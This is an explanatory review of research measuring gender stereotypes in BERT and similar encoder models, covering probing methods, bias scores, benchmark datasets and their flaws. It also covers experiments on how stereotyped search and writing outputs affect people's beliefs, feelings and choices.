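*Share of job-title embeddings that matched the stated gender*

The overall figure of 43.71% overstates how well the model uses context, because it includes titles like "verpleegster", where the word itself indicates the gender. With the general form, the side a title landed on varied with the job, but hardly at all with whether the sentence said "he" or "she". Titles of jobs that mostly men do landed on the male side in 93% of sentences about men and 91% of sentences about women, since only 9% of the latter matched the subject's gender. Titles of jobs that mostly women do landed on the male side in 40% of sentences, whether the subject was a man or a woman.

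The test counts only which side an embedding falls on, so "she" might have moved "plumber" towards the female side without pushing it across. The score also leaves out the constant the classifier adds to place its boundary. Unless that constant is near zero, a score of zero isn't quite the dividing line the classifier learned.

The model was also trained on less than 1% as much text as Google's BERT, and a larger model might use context better. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their single gender direction mixes the effect of female word endings with that of stereotypes. They suggest examining earlier layers to separate the two.

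### Where in BERT gender sits

The smaller version of English BERT has twelve layers, and each one updates every word's embedding using the words around it. In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2020) wrote two versions of a passage that differed only in gendered words, and used the differences between their embeddings to find a gender direction in each layer. Most of these directions closely resembled the one in the input embeddings, which BERT looks up before it uses any context, so later layers seem to add little new information about gender. That may help explain why "she" had so little effect on the Dutch job titles, though that result came from a different model in a different language.

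Each layer also contains twelve attention heads. A head computes how much information each word should take from every other word, so "plumber" could take in information from "she". In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) estimated how much each of the 144 heads contributes to a standard measure of stereotyped associations. Most contributed almost nothing, and the few that contributed a lot were scattered across all the layers.

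*Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models* (2021) examined BERT's attention heads using 60,548 Wikipedia sentences. It traced much of the increase in bias to the parameters that determine which words a head attends to. It also tested the heads on sentences from a Reddit forum known for its hostility to women. In one head with a high bias score, the attention between "emotional" and "women" was 0.0167, and it fell to 0.0073 when "men" replaced "women". Over 500 sentences, the high-scoring heads gave significantly more attention to the gender word when it fitted the stereotype, and the other heads did not.

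Limisiewicz and Mareček rotated the axes of the embedding space to suit their search, and then found stereotype information in only 18 to 80 dimensions, depending on the model. This need not contradict the Dutch result, because information can be spread over many of the model's own numbers and still lie along a few directions. In the toy example above, gender depends equally on both numbers, but if you turn the axes by 45 degrees, it depends on only one.

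Some of their dimensions encoded both stereotypes and factual gender, as one would expect if BERT learns the two in the same way. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found a similar overlap in two text-writing models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they switched off the 50 neurons (single computing units) that contributed most to certain stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer to questions about factual gender also fell, from 91% to 80%. BERT may not work identically, but there too a component that carries a stereotype may also be needed to connect "woman" with "she".

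### Encoded information and used information

Researchers can use a separate classifier to read gender from BERT's embeddings, but BERT itself may never use that information. Similarly, an outsider could guess most employees' gender from the first names stored in a payroll program, even if the program calculates pay only from hours and hourly rates.

Information can also be available to the model even when it is missing from the place a researcher looks. In "she is a plumber", the embedding of "plumber" may lean male, but BERT could still use the embedding of "she" to fill a later gap. The Dutch experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would call the plumber "he". A classifier's failure to detect gender doesn't prove that gender is absent either. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) compares the usual classifier with other checks, such as whether a word that leans towards one gender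 has neighbours that lean the same way.

To find out whether a model uses the gender information it encodes, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Van der Wal and colleagues first tested whether their LSTM treated a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. An occupation's gender score predicted the result fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6. When they removed gender information from the input embeddings, the bias in the similarity test shrank, so the model had been using at least some of that information.

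The first round of removal mainly reduced the female lean in the embeddings, but it mainly reduced the male lean in the similarity test, and the researchers had no explanation for this difference. So even when a model uses gender information, its embeddings may be a poor guide to which outputs will change.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained small models to rate the emotion in tweets from BERT's embeddings. Removing the gender direction made the ratings depend less on whether a sentence mentioned a man or a woman. However, they kept BERT fixed, and fine-tuning could change which information matters. In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT to sort biographies by occupation and then switched off its attention heads in turn. They found no single layer or head responsible for the bias. Some heads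 mattered more than others for rare occupations with a lopsided gender balance, but different heads mattered when the researchers fine-tuned BERT again.

Their method was less precise than that of Yang and colleagues because it switched off the head in the same position in all twelve layers at once, so it could easily have missed a single biased head. But the change from one round of fine-tuning to the next is a problem for anyone trying to predict how a finished classifier will treat women by locating the stereotype in the downloaded model.

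## Measuring gender stereotypes in BERT

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BERT, with the first word of "he is a doctor" hidden, assigns "he" a probability of 0.615. As with "he is a programmer", that number means little without a baseline.

### The log probability bias score

Kurita and colleagues combined the probabilities from their pronoun test into one number, the log probability bias score. For each pronoun, they divided its probability when the job was visible by its baseline probability when the job was hidden, and took the natural logarithm of the ratio. They then subtracted the result for "she" from the result for "he".

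In symbols:

score = log( p(he | job visible) / p(he | job hidden) ) − log( p(she | job visible) / p(she | job hidden) )

Suppose the probability of "he" rises from 0.4 with the job hidden to 0.6 with it visible, while that of "she" falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The first logarithm is 0.41 and the second is −0.69, so the score is 1.10. Undoing the logarithm gives 3, so the word "programmer" tripled the ratio of "he" to "she", from 2:1 to 6:1. A positive score means that the job shifts BERT towards "he", and a negative score means a shift towards "she".

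The baseline removes from the score any preference for "he" that doesn't depend on the job. If BERT favoured "he" by 2:1 before every job title, every job would score zero.

### The older cosine test

Kurita and colleagues wanted a new measure because an older one had given erratic results on models like BERT. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and two other researchers introduced in 2017, imitates a psychological test that times how quickly people pair ideas such as "woman" and "family". Instead of reaction times it uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Each male or female word w gets a number:

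s(w) = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

The effect size is the average for the male words minus the average for the female words, divided by the standard deviation across all the words. A program then shuffles the words between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces a bigger gap.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted this test to BERT. The adapted method, SEAT, puts each word into a bland sentence such as "This is Katie" and compares the sentence embeddings. The link between male names and careers had an effect size of 0.08 in sentences and 0.21 for the names alone, and neither was statistically significant.

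Other results made May and colleagues doubt SEAT itself. In BERT, the test of maths against the arts gave a p-value of 0.00001, and the test of science against the arts gave 0.14, though one would expect similar results. They also tested whether BERT links women's names with incompetence. The effect size was −0.81 for bare words, 0.39 in bland sentences and 1.17 in sentences about an engineer. Only the last was significant, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They concluded that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that a model is free of it.

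Kurita and colleagues then ran the cosine test and their own score on BERT, using similar word lists for both. These are the effect sizes for the three tests about gender:

| Association | Cosine test | Log probability bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Men with maths, women with the arts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 0.88 | 0.96 |

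All of the results from their score were significant at the 1% level, while none of the cosine results were. They concluded that their score is the more sensitive measure.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds because, for science and the arts, the two effect sizes are close and the results differ mainly in whether they passed the significance test. Passing depends partly on the number of words to shuffle, and Kurita and colleagues had to drop words that weren't in BERT's vocabulary. The two tests also shuffled different lists, the gendered words in one and the career or family words in the other.

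Husse and Spitz (2022) tried to reproduce these results in *Mind Your Bias*. Using shortened word lists like the original ones, they got a nonsignificant effect size of 0.54 for careers and family, instead of 1.13. With the full lists, they got 1.00. Across all their experiments, which also covered race and disability, the cosine tests produced more significant results than the log probability bias score did, the reverse of the original finding.

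The link between gender and occupations was more robust, with an effect size on the log probability bias score of 0.92 to 0.99 across three versions of the word lists. A cosine test using word embeddings instead of sentence embeddings gave 1.03, close to the 0.98 that Tan and Celis originally reported. It is therefore doubtful that the newer score is generally more sensitive, but two quite different methods show that BERT links gender with occupations.

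### A lean towards "he" in praise and in insults

Kurita and colleagues also applied their score to much longer lists and counted the entries that BERT associated more strongly with "he" than with "she".

| List | Entries | Tied more to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| High-paid job titles | 1,000 | 88.5% |
| Technology skills from job adverts | 17,649 | 84.0% |
| Positive traits | 234 | 80.0% |
| Negative traits | 292 | 78.9% |

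The shares for positive and negative traits are almost identical. They differ by 1.1 percentage points, which amounts to two or three adjectives on the positive list. If BERT linked men with good qualities and women with bad ones, the share for positive traits would be high and the share for negative traits low. BERT seems to lean towards "he" when a sentence describes a person, whether the description is a compliment or an insult.

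This is a little surprising, since the baseline is supposed to remove any general preference for "he", but it removes only the preference that BERT shows when the description is hidden. If BERT's probabilities were consistent, that baseline would be an average over all the words that might fill the second gap, weighted by their likelihood. Four fifths of a list of adjectives could then shift BERT towards "he" only if some other words, perhaps fewer but more common ones, shifted it towards "she". That would fit a model in which a person is male by default and particular words make the person female. But BERT's probabilities may not be consistent in this way, so this is only one possible explanation.

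A male default also changes how to read the 88.5% for well-paid jobs. BERT ties around 80% of ordinary adjectives to "he" in the same kind of sentence, so the excess for well-paid jobs is closer to nine percentage points than to the 38.5 implied by a 50% baseline. Kurita and colleagues took those jobs from the top of a payroll with 6,882 entries and didn't report the figure for the rest, so we can't tell whether the excess is related to high pay. The shares also ignore the strength of each association, since a job that BERT barely ties to "he" counts as much as one it ties strongly.

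### Jobs that women and men do equally often

In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) used American employment data for 2019 to choose 60 occupations, so that they could separate stereotypes from workforce statistics. Women made up 88.3% to 98.7% of workers in 20 of the occupations, 0.7% to 3.3% in another 20, and 48.5% to 53.3% in the remaining 20. The researchers combined each occupation with 18 words or phrases for a person, such as "my mother", and five sentence patterns. This produced 5,400 English sentences, including "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work."

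For each sentence, they calculated the same logarithm as Kurita and colleagues but kept the results for male and female words separate. Undoing the logarithm gives the factor by which naming the job typically multiplies the word's probability.

| Jobs | Female words: score | Factor | Male words: score | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
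| Mostly women | 0.50 | 1.65 | −0.68 | 0.51 |

For the balanced jobs, naming the job cuts the probability of a female word by about 30% and raises that of a male word by about 5%, so the ratio of male to female probability grows by roughly half. For jobs that mostly men do, the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.7, and for jobs that mostly women do, it falls to less than a third of its baseline.

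On average, BERT's associations follow the gender makeup of the workforce, but with an extra lean towards men. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the default worker is male unless the job is typically female. These results are better evidence of a male default than the trait lists because they can be compared with employment data. BERT leans male even for gender-balanced jobs, which a model that matched the data would treat as neutral.

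The averages hide large differences between jobs. "Housekeeper", "nurse", "receptionist" and "secretary" are strongly associated with women, while "paralegal", "billing clerk" and "dental hygienist" are hardly associated with them at all, although women do at least 88% of the work in all of these jobs. BERT may have learned a familiar image of nurses and secretaries, or its training data may have contained too little about billing clerks. Some titles are also ambiguous. A "taper" is someone who tapes plasterboard, but the word probably appeared in the training data mostly in the sense of narrowing to a point.

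Bartl and colleagues call the result for balanced jobs a representational harm because it makes the women who do those jobs invisible. They measured probabilities inside a model, so their result is evidence of a risk of that harm. Under their definition, an association is a representational harm only if it departs from the statistics, so BERT's link between women and nursing would not count.

The method failed in German. Female words scored about 2.1 and male words about 1.4 in all three groups of jobs, including those done mostly by men and those done mostly by women. This happened because German job titles usually reveal the worker's gender. In "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau" (my mother, the firefighter), the ending "-frau" means "woman", so BERT can predict a female word from grammar alone. The test therefore measured agreement between word forms, which hid any stereotype.

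### Choosing between two sentences

Pronoun tests use very simple sentences written by researchers. Two newer tests draw on a wider range of people, using pairs of sentences written by paid online workers in the United States. One sentence in each pair is more stereotypical than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotypical sentence as more likely. A score of 50 is meant to be neutral.

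*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 sentence pairs, of which 262 are about gender. The two sentences in a pair are supposed to differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, the first sentence describes an important discovery as "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second replaces "female" with "male".

BERT has no direct way to compute the probability of a whole sentence, so Nangia and colleagues approximated it. They hid the words that the two sentences share, one at a time, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that BERT gave to them:

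score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all the other words in S)

Here each uᵢ is a shared word. The words that differ, "female" and "male", always stay visible because some group words are more common than others. "John" is more frequent than "Shaniqua" in most text, so a model might assign a higher probability to a sentence about John without having learned any stereotype. The formula instead measures how well the rest of the sentence fits, given who it is about.

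BERT scored 60.5 overall and 58.0 on the gender pairs. The gender score corresponds to about 152 of 262 pairs, where an even split would be 131. Random choice would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a hundred tries, so BERT probably has a real but modest preference. RoBERTa scored 57.3 on gender, a difference of about two pairs.

In *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) kept the group the same and varied how the sentence describes it. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". "Soft" is the stereotype, "determined" contradicts it, and "fish" is nonsense, included to check that a model understands the sentence at all. In a second set of examples, the model has to choose which of three sentences should come next.

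The smaller BERT got a stereotype score of 58.3 and the larger one 59.3, but those scores cover gender, professions, race and religion together, and only about 12% of the examples are in the gender category. The gender score of 63.9 that Nadeem and colleagues discuss is for a combination of BERT and two versions of GPT-2, a text-writing model, so it shouldn't be quoted as BERT's.

The nonsense option turns out to be useful. The smaller RoBERTa scored 50.5 for stereotypes, which looks almost perfectly neutral. But it also preferred nonsense to a sensible answer in about a third of cases, compared with about 15% for BERT. A model can come out as unbiased because it is guessing. Nadeem and colleagues therefore combined the two results into a single score:

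combined = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

BERT's combined score is 85.4 × 41.7 / 50, or 71.2 out of a possible 100. This score is harder to interpret, because avoiding nonsense more often can offset more stereotyping.

### Faulty test pairs

A pair is informative only if preferring one sentence reflects a stereotype, and many pairs in both datasets fail this condition. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues audited tests of this kind in 2021. According to Delobelle and colleagues, the audit found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and errors in StereoSet, and quality problems in CrowS-Pairs. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) draw on the same audit to list typos, missing words and pairs whose sentences differ in several ways at once. They consider it a more serious flaw when a pair compares groups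 or traits that aren't comparable.

Nangia and colleagues, who built CrowS-Pairs, had noticed some of these problems. They asked new workers to judge 100 examples each from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and a majority accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet ones. They had an interest in CrowS-Pairs scoring higher, but even its figure means that one pair in five was doubtful. They also found 23 pairs like "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters". These sentences express much the same belief, so it is unclear what a preference for either would mean.

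A deeper problem with StereoSet is that a model gets a perfect score only if it has no overall preference between stereotypes and their opposites. In one example, "The chef made ___ food", the stereotype is "delicious" and its opposite is "disgusting". Nadeem and colleagues admit that this could be a problem, since chefs usually do make good food. Some of the 58.3 score may reflect ordinary knowledge about the world.

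Strazda and Spanakis (2025), in *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, sorted the faults they found in CrowS-Pairs into three kinds while translating it:

- An extra difference, as when "the elderly man" becomes "the young athletic man".
- A double switch, as in the example about hunters, where both the group and the meaning change.
- A mismatch of categories, as when a sentence about poor people is paired with one about white people instead of rich people.

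They repaired such pairs in the Dutch version and dropped 45 others. They also tested the original BERT on a revised English version, where its gender score was 60.2, up slightly from 58.0 on the first version. Badly written sentences therefore don't fully explain BERT's preference. The increase amounts to about six pairs, more than a quarter of the 21 pairs by which the original result exceeded an even split, so correcting the wording can change the score by as much as many of the reported differences between models.

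StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are still in use. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet a foundational work with a robust evaluation framework. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) praises the closely matched pairs in CrowS-Pairs but warns that short, isolated sentences reveal little about bias that builds up over a longer text.

### Measures that disagree

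CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet rank BERT and RoBERTa in opposite orders, although tests that measure the same thing should mostly agree on which models have more of it. On CrowS-Pairs as a whole, the larger RoBERTa model scores 64.1 and the smaller BERT model 60.5, so RoBERTa looks more biased. On StereoSet, RoBERTa scores 54.8 and BERT 58.3, so BERT looks more biased. When Nangia and colleagues applied the CrowS-Pairs formula to StereoSet's single-sentence examples, the models tied at 60.8. The choice of formula can apparently change the ranking even when the sentences come from the same dataset.

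Husse and Spitz compared four measures on BERT across eight kinds of bias, only some of them about gender. Two versions of SEAT, one using the embedding of the whole sentence and the other that of the key word, had a correlation of −0.44. The log probability bias score's correlations with the other three measures ranged from −0.14 to 0.23. Eight data points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but two versions of the same test should agree more closely.

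Husse and Spitz traced part of the inconsistency among published results to mistakes. For another model, ELMo, the original SEAT program had retrieved character embeddings instead of word embeddings, and Tan and Celis had built on that program. Correcting such errors made the published results more consistent, though small design choices still changed the scores.

Delobelle and colleagues also found that many measures are incompatible, and that results depend heavily on the sentence patterns, the word lists and the choice of embedding. They recommend avoiding embedding-based measures and testing finished applications instead. Husse and Spitz, however, found the embedding-based tests more robust than the log probability bias score, so the reviewers disagree about which measures to trust. Testing applications avoids that dispute and is closer to what most people worry about.

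The wording of the test sentences also matters. BehnamGhader and Milios (2022), in *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, measured how much the log probability of a sentence varies when only the gender word changes. English BERT scored 0.63 on sentence patterns they wrote themselves and 5.43 on patterns taken from Reddit. The Reddit sentences also differ in subject, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone. They made a closer comparison for ethnicity and found that "Americans" and "people from the United States" can produce different associations. They also found that BERT handles negation badly, which is another reason to distrust pairs like the one about hunters.

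### Tests with only two genders

Almost all of these tests compare men with women. The log probability bias score subtracts a score for "she" from a score for "he", so it can't measure bias against anyone else. BERT could give "they" almost no chance of referring to an individual programmer and still score zero, which is supposed to mean no bias.

Bartl and colleagues acknowledge that they treat gender as binary, and that leaving out non-binary people can itself create representational harm. This would be the erasure discussed earlier, which a test that leaves out the same people can't detect.

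Adding a third pronoun is possible in principle. Kurita and colleagues say their method extends to more than two groups, and the measure BehnamGhader and Milios used works with any number of terms. But "they" usually refers to several people and takes a plural verb, so a low probability for "they" before "is a programmer" could reflect grammar alone, much as the German scores did.

Tests that use first names have a related problem. Husse and Spitz point out that names also carry information about age, race and religion, so a difference between the results for "Katie" and "Adam" may not be due to gender alone. They recommend using words such as "woman" and "man" instead, which solves that problem but still treats gender as two categories.

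### From a score to a harm

Truong and colleagues argue that a valid measure of unfairness needs an explicit definition of unfairness before anyone designs a test. They wrote about systems that generate text and images, but their definition is useful here too. It requires that people who are equally deserving have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever group they belong to:

F(· | s, d) = F(· | s′, d)

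F is the distribution of benefits or harms, s and s′ are two groups, and d is how deserving someone is. For a program that ranks job applications, the groups could be women and men, d could be an applicant's qualifications, and the benefit could be an interview.

The log probability bias score compares two groups, but it uses no data on qualifications or interviews. Neither do SEAT, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A high score on any of these measures can show that BERT associates gender with certain jobs or traits, which supports one part of the argument that it discriminates. The scores don't measure how many women lose an interview, and a model with twice the score doesn't necessarily do twice the harm.

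A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more representational harm either. If a writing assistant suggests BERT's most likely word, and that word is already "he", increasing its lead by half doesn't change the text.

Low scores need at least as much caution. Nangia and colleagues warn that someone could use a good result on CrowS-Pairs to falsely claim that a model is free of bias, and *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A developer who wants to know whether a CV-ranking tool treats women fairly would learn more by giving it matched applications from women and men than by running any of these tests on the underlying model.

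## What stereotyped outputs do to the people who see them

Few people will ever look at BERT's embeddings, but many see the output of software built on encoder models. A stereotype could become visible in several ways:

- Someone searches a directory of freelancers for a programmer and gets a first page of mostly men, because the model places men's profiles closer to the word "programmer".
- A job site recommends nursing vacancies to a woman and medical ones to a man with the same background.
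- A classifier files a female surgeon's biography under "nurse".
- A writing tool suggests "he" in a sentence about an engineer.

These examples are invented, but the first three are typical encoder tasks. Some researchers would call such outputs harmful even if they had no effect on readers. But to show that the outputs lead to unfair treatment by influencing the people who see them, we need evidence that they change what those people believe, feel or do. Most of that evidence comes from studies of pictures and search pages, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of BERT.

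### Which errors people find harmful

The most careful test is *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024). The team included Barocas and Blodgett, who had criticised researchers in the field for not measuring the harms they worried about. The team studied photo search, where software sometimes detects objects that aren't there. For example, a search for "oven" might return a picture of a woman with no oven in it.

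They first asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically associated with women or men. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, got a yes from more than half of the participants. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 others, including keyboards, which earlier researchers had treated as stereotypically male. Researchers also chose many of the word lists used to test BERT, so some of those lists may contain associations that few other people would call stereotypes.

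BERT's embeddings were a poor substitute for asking people. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings to predict which objects in a larger set people would call stereotyped. The best classifier scored 74% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and it failed to identify "handbag" as stereotyped.

They then distinguished two kinds of harm. A pragmatic harm is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. An experiential harm is a bad feeling that someone reports.

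In a test for pragmatic harm, 600 people, half of them women, saw a page of search results with five correct photos and three errors. One group saw results for "oven" in which the three errors were pictures of women. For a second group, the errors were pictures of men. A third group saw the same photos as the first, but as results for "bowl". This was possible because the five correct photos contained both objects. Some participants saw a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes instead.

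Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, such as who uses ovens more and how competent women are, and about their attitudes, including pity, respect and patronising forms of sexism. To measure behaviour, the study also had them tag and caption new photos. This task was realistic because online workers like them often label the data that developers use to train models. After correcting for the number of tests, Wang and colleagues found no significant differences on any of these measures.

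The preregistered experiment did not find the effect that the researchers had predicted. The effect may still exist, because a comparison with about 200 people per group will often miss an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, and three wrong photos are little exposure.

The results for feelings were different. In one experiment, 100 people rated from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found various errors. In another, 300 people rated errors involving a wider range of objects by how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt.

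| Difference in ratings | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing minus neutral errors, 100 people | 1.06 | 0.18* |
| Reinforcing minus violating errors, 100 people | 0.73 | −0.16* |
| Reinforcing minus neutral errors, 300 people | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcing minus violating errors, 300 people | 0.25 | −0.34 |

*\* Not statistically significant*

Women consistently rated errors that reinforce a stereotype as worse than neutral ones, by up to about one point. In the larger experiment, men were more bothered by errors that violate a stereotype, especially errors about things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that these men may have felt their masculinity was threatened, or that the reaction may partly reflect hostility to transgender people. They argue that designers should give such reactions less weight.

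That seems reasonable, but it means that reports of distress aren't enough to decide which errors matter. Someone also has to judge whether the distress is a good reason to change the software.

These participants were also rating errors that the researchers had pointed out to them. Wang and colleagues compare this to reading about an error in the news or noticing a pattern oneself. Someone who gets a skewed list of freelancers may not notice the skew, and so may feel nothing about it. Research cited in *Representativeness and face-ism*, an audit of image search, suggests that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results. But biased results might change people's beliefs even if they don't notice the bias.

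### Beliefs about who does which job

Skewed search results can change people's estimates of how many women do a job, but only slightly. Kay, Matuszek and Munson tested this in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, published in 2015. They asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations are women and waited two weeks. The same people then saw image results with a manipulated share of women and immediately answered again. The best fit to the answers, with all shares written as fractions, was:

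new estimate = 0.07 + 0.07 × share of women on the page + 0.80 × old estimate

Raising the share of women on the page from 10% to 50% would therefore raise the estimate by about 3 percentage points. Real pages are usually less skewed than that. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) reported that women made up 11% of Google's top image results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives. By the same formula, seeing that page instead of an accurate one would lower someone's estimate by about 1 percentage point.

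Stereotyped outputs may affect people's sense of belonging more than their beliefs. In *An Image of Society* (2021), Metaxa and colleagues varied the share of women and people of colour in search results for occupations. This affected viewers' impressions of an occupation and their sense of belonging in it, and viewers' own gender and race also made a difference. Wang and colleagues describe the changes in belief in this study and in Kay and colleagues' work as very small, but see the loss of belonging as consistent with their own results on feelings. Feeling out of place could discourage a woman from applying for a job even if she knows exactly how many women do it.

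The best evidence on duration comes from Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*. Their 423 participants used Google to find either pictures or news text about 22 occupations each, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Ignoring direction, the associations were 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in the control group. Gaps between groups were much larger for some jobs. "Model" averaged −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

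Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the arts. Three days later, only the picture group still showed a significantly stronger bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and its scores were less stable across their experiments. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the results were similar for men and women, whereas the feelings that Wang and colleagues measured differed by gender.

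### Hiring choices

Much larger effects appear when people know nothing about the job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 participants image results for occupations that most Americans have never heard of, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Either 90% or 50% of the workers pictured were men, ratios taken from real Google results for "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality.

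Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to assume the worker was a man. After a balanced page, they chose a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time, compared with 31% after a page of mostly men. They then chose between a male and a female applicant, shown in photographs, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after a balanced page. In a separate experiment with 128 people, the gap between pages of mostly women and pages of mostly men was about 33 points.

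In the experiment with balanced pages, though, pages of mostly men hardly changed what people already assumed, and most of the difference came from the balanced pages. In another experiment, with 137 people, pages of mostly men did strengthen the male assumption, but only about a third as much as pages with 70% women weakened it. So a stereotyped page may do more to keep a belief in place than to create one. That could still matter a great deal to people who think the harm is in entrenching a hierarchy.

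The 24-point gap is not a reliable estimate for real hiring, because participants had no CVs to read and chose immediately after seeing the pictures. Someone hiring a nurse or a programmer can compare qualifications and has held beliefs about the job for years.

### Words instead of pictures

BERT works with text, and the evidence for text is more mixed. In the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, the associations of people who searched for news text differed from the control group's by only 0.001. A likely reason is that text can leave gender out, while a photograph of a doctor almost always suggests one. However, the researchers could rule out only text effects of 0.11 or more, nearly twice the effect they found for pictures, so text could have a modest effect that they missed.

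People who work with a strongly stereotyped writing assistant produce more stereotyped text, as Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) found in *Contaminated Collaboration*. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional student, using biographies that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote without AI, some used a neutral chatbot, and some used a chatbot with hidden instructions to recommend stereotypical careers. The suggested job matched the gender stereotype in 71% of plans written with the biased chatbot, 45% written without AI and 39% written with the neutral chatbot.

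They also measured the share of sentences that described the person as independent or ambitious. This share was higher in plans about men, by 0.24 with the biased chatbot, 0.03 with the neutral chatbot and 0.12 without AI. A fine-tuned version of BERT classified the sentences. If it associates women with warmth, it could exaggerate the gap, but this wouldn't easily explain why the gap differed so much between groups.

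This is good evidence that stereotypes can pass from software into people's writing. It is weaker evidence about their beliefs, since a student might accept a suggestion without believing anything new. The chatbot was also prompted to stereotype, and BERT's unprompted stereotyping is milder.

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people wrote stories with predictive text, where single-word suggestions are closer to what BERT can produce. The stories stayed stereotypical even when the suggested words went against the stereotype. Writers evidently have their own stereotypes, so BERT isn't necessarily the source of a stereotype in a sentence written with its help.

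### What has to be true for BERT to have these effects

Applying these results to BERT requires several assumptions, one of which is that its associations change the output people see. If a search tool ranks profiles mostly by skills and location, a link between "programmer" and "he" might never change the order.

The skew also has to be large enough. Vlasceanu and Amodio compared pages with 90% and 50% men, and a model that moved one woman from fifth to seventh place would produce a much weaker contrast. The output must also reveal gender through names, pronouns or photographs. A directory of freelancers often does, so BERT could produce a skewed page of faces without processing any images. The picture experiments are quite relevant to such a directory but have little relevance to a list of anonymous job titles.

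Finally, the effect has to hold for familiar jobs. BERT's best-documented stereotypes are about nurses, secretaries and programmers, and people already have firm beliefs about those jobs. The small shifts that Kay and colleagues measured are therefore probably a better guide to the effect of BERT's stereotypes than the large shifts for perukers.

### One exposure and many

A sceptic could reasonably say that a one-point change in someone's estimate, perhaps gone by the next day, is hardly a social harm. The usual reply is that people see such outputs repeatedly. Kay and colleagues appeal to cultivation theory, which holds that years of watching television shape people's view of the world. Vlasceanu and Amodio also expect the effects of repeated exposure to add up, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the effects they failed to find are too diffuse and long-term for a short survey to detect.

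Whether small effects add up depends on how much of each one survives until the next. Suppose someone believes that half the workers in an occupation are women, and keeps seeing pages where only 10% are. As a rough illustration, let each page close 7% of the remaining distance between the belief and the page, and let a fraction r of the accumulated shift survive until the next page. The shift then approaches a limit:

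limit = 0.07 × 40 / (1 − 0.93r) percentage points

| Share that survives between pages | Eventual shift |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 points |
| Half | 5.2 points |
| 90% | 17 points |
| All | 40 points |

The same small effect could therefore stay trivial or eventually replace the original belief. None of these experiments measured r, and the three-day follow-up by Guilbeault and colleagues used only the disputed implicit test.

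The skew in image results seems to last. Kay and colleagues estimated that, for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, about 45% of the people in Google's 2013 image results would be women. Metaxa and colleagues put the figure at 42% several years later. Rohrbach and colleagues (2026) found that women still made up well under half of the people in image results for political searches, though the evidence that the search engine itself was responsible was mixed. Users may also contribute to the skew. Participants in the work by Kay and colleagues gave higher quality ratings to results that matched the stereotype, so a company that tunes its search engine to please users could preserve it.

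But people also meet actual nurses and programmers, which probably pulls their beliefs back towards reality. Before Kay and colleagues showed participants any manipulated results, the participants were already good at estimating the share of women in different jobs, despite whatever stereotypes they had seen on television and online. The real shares explained about 72% of the variation in their estimates. Repeated stereotypes are more worrying where people have little experience to correct them, as when a teenager wonders what engineers are like.

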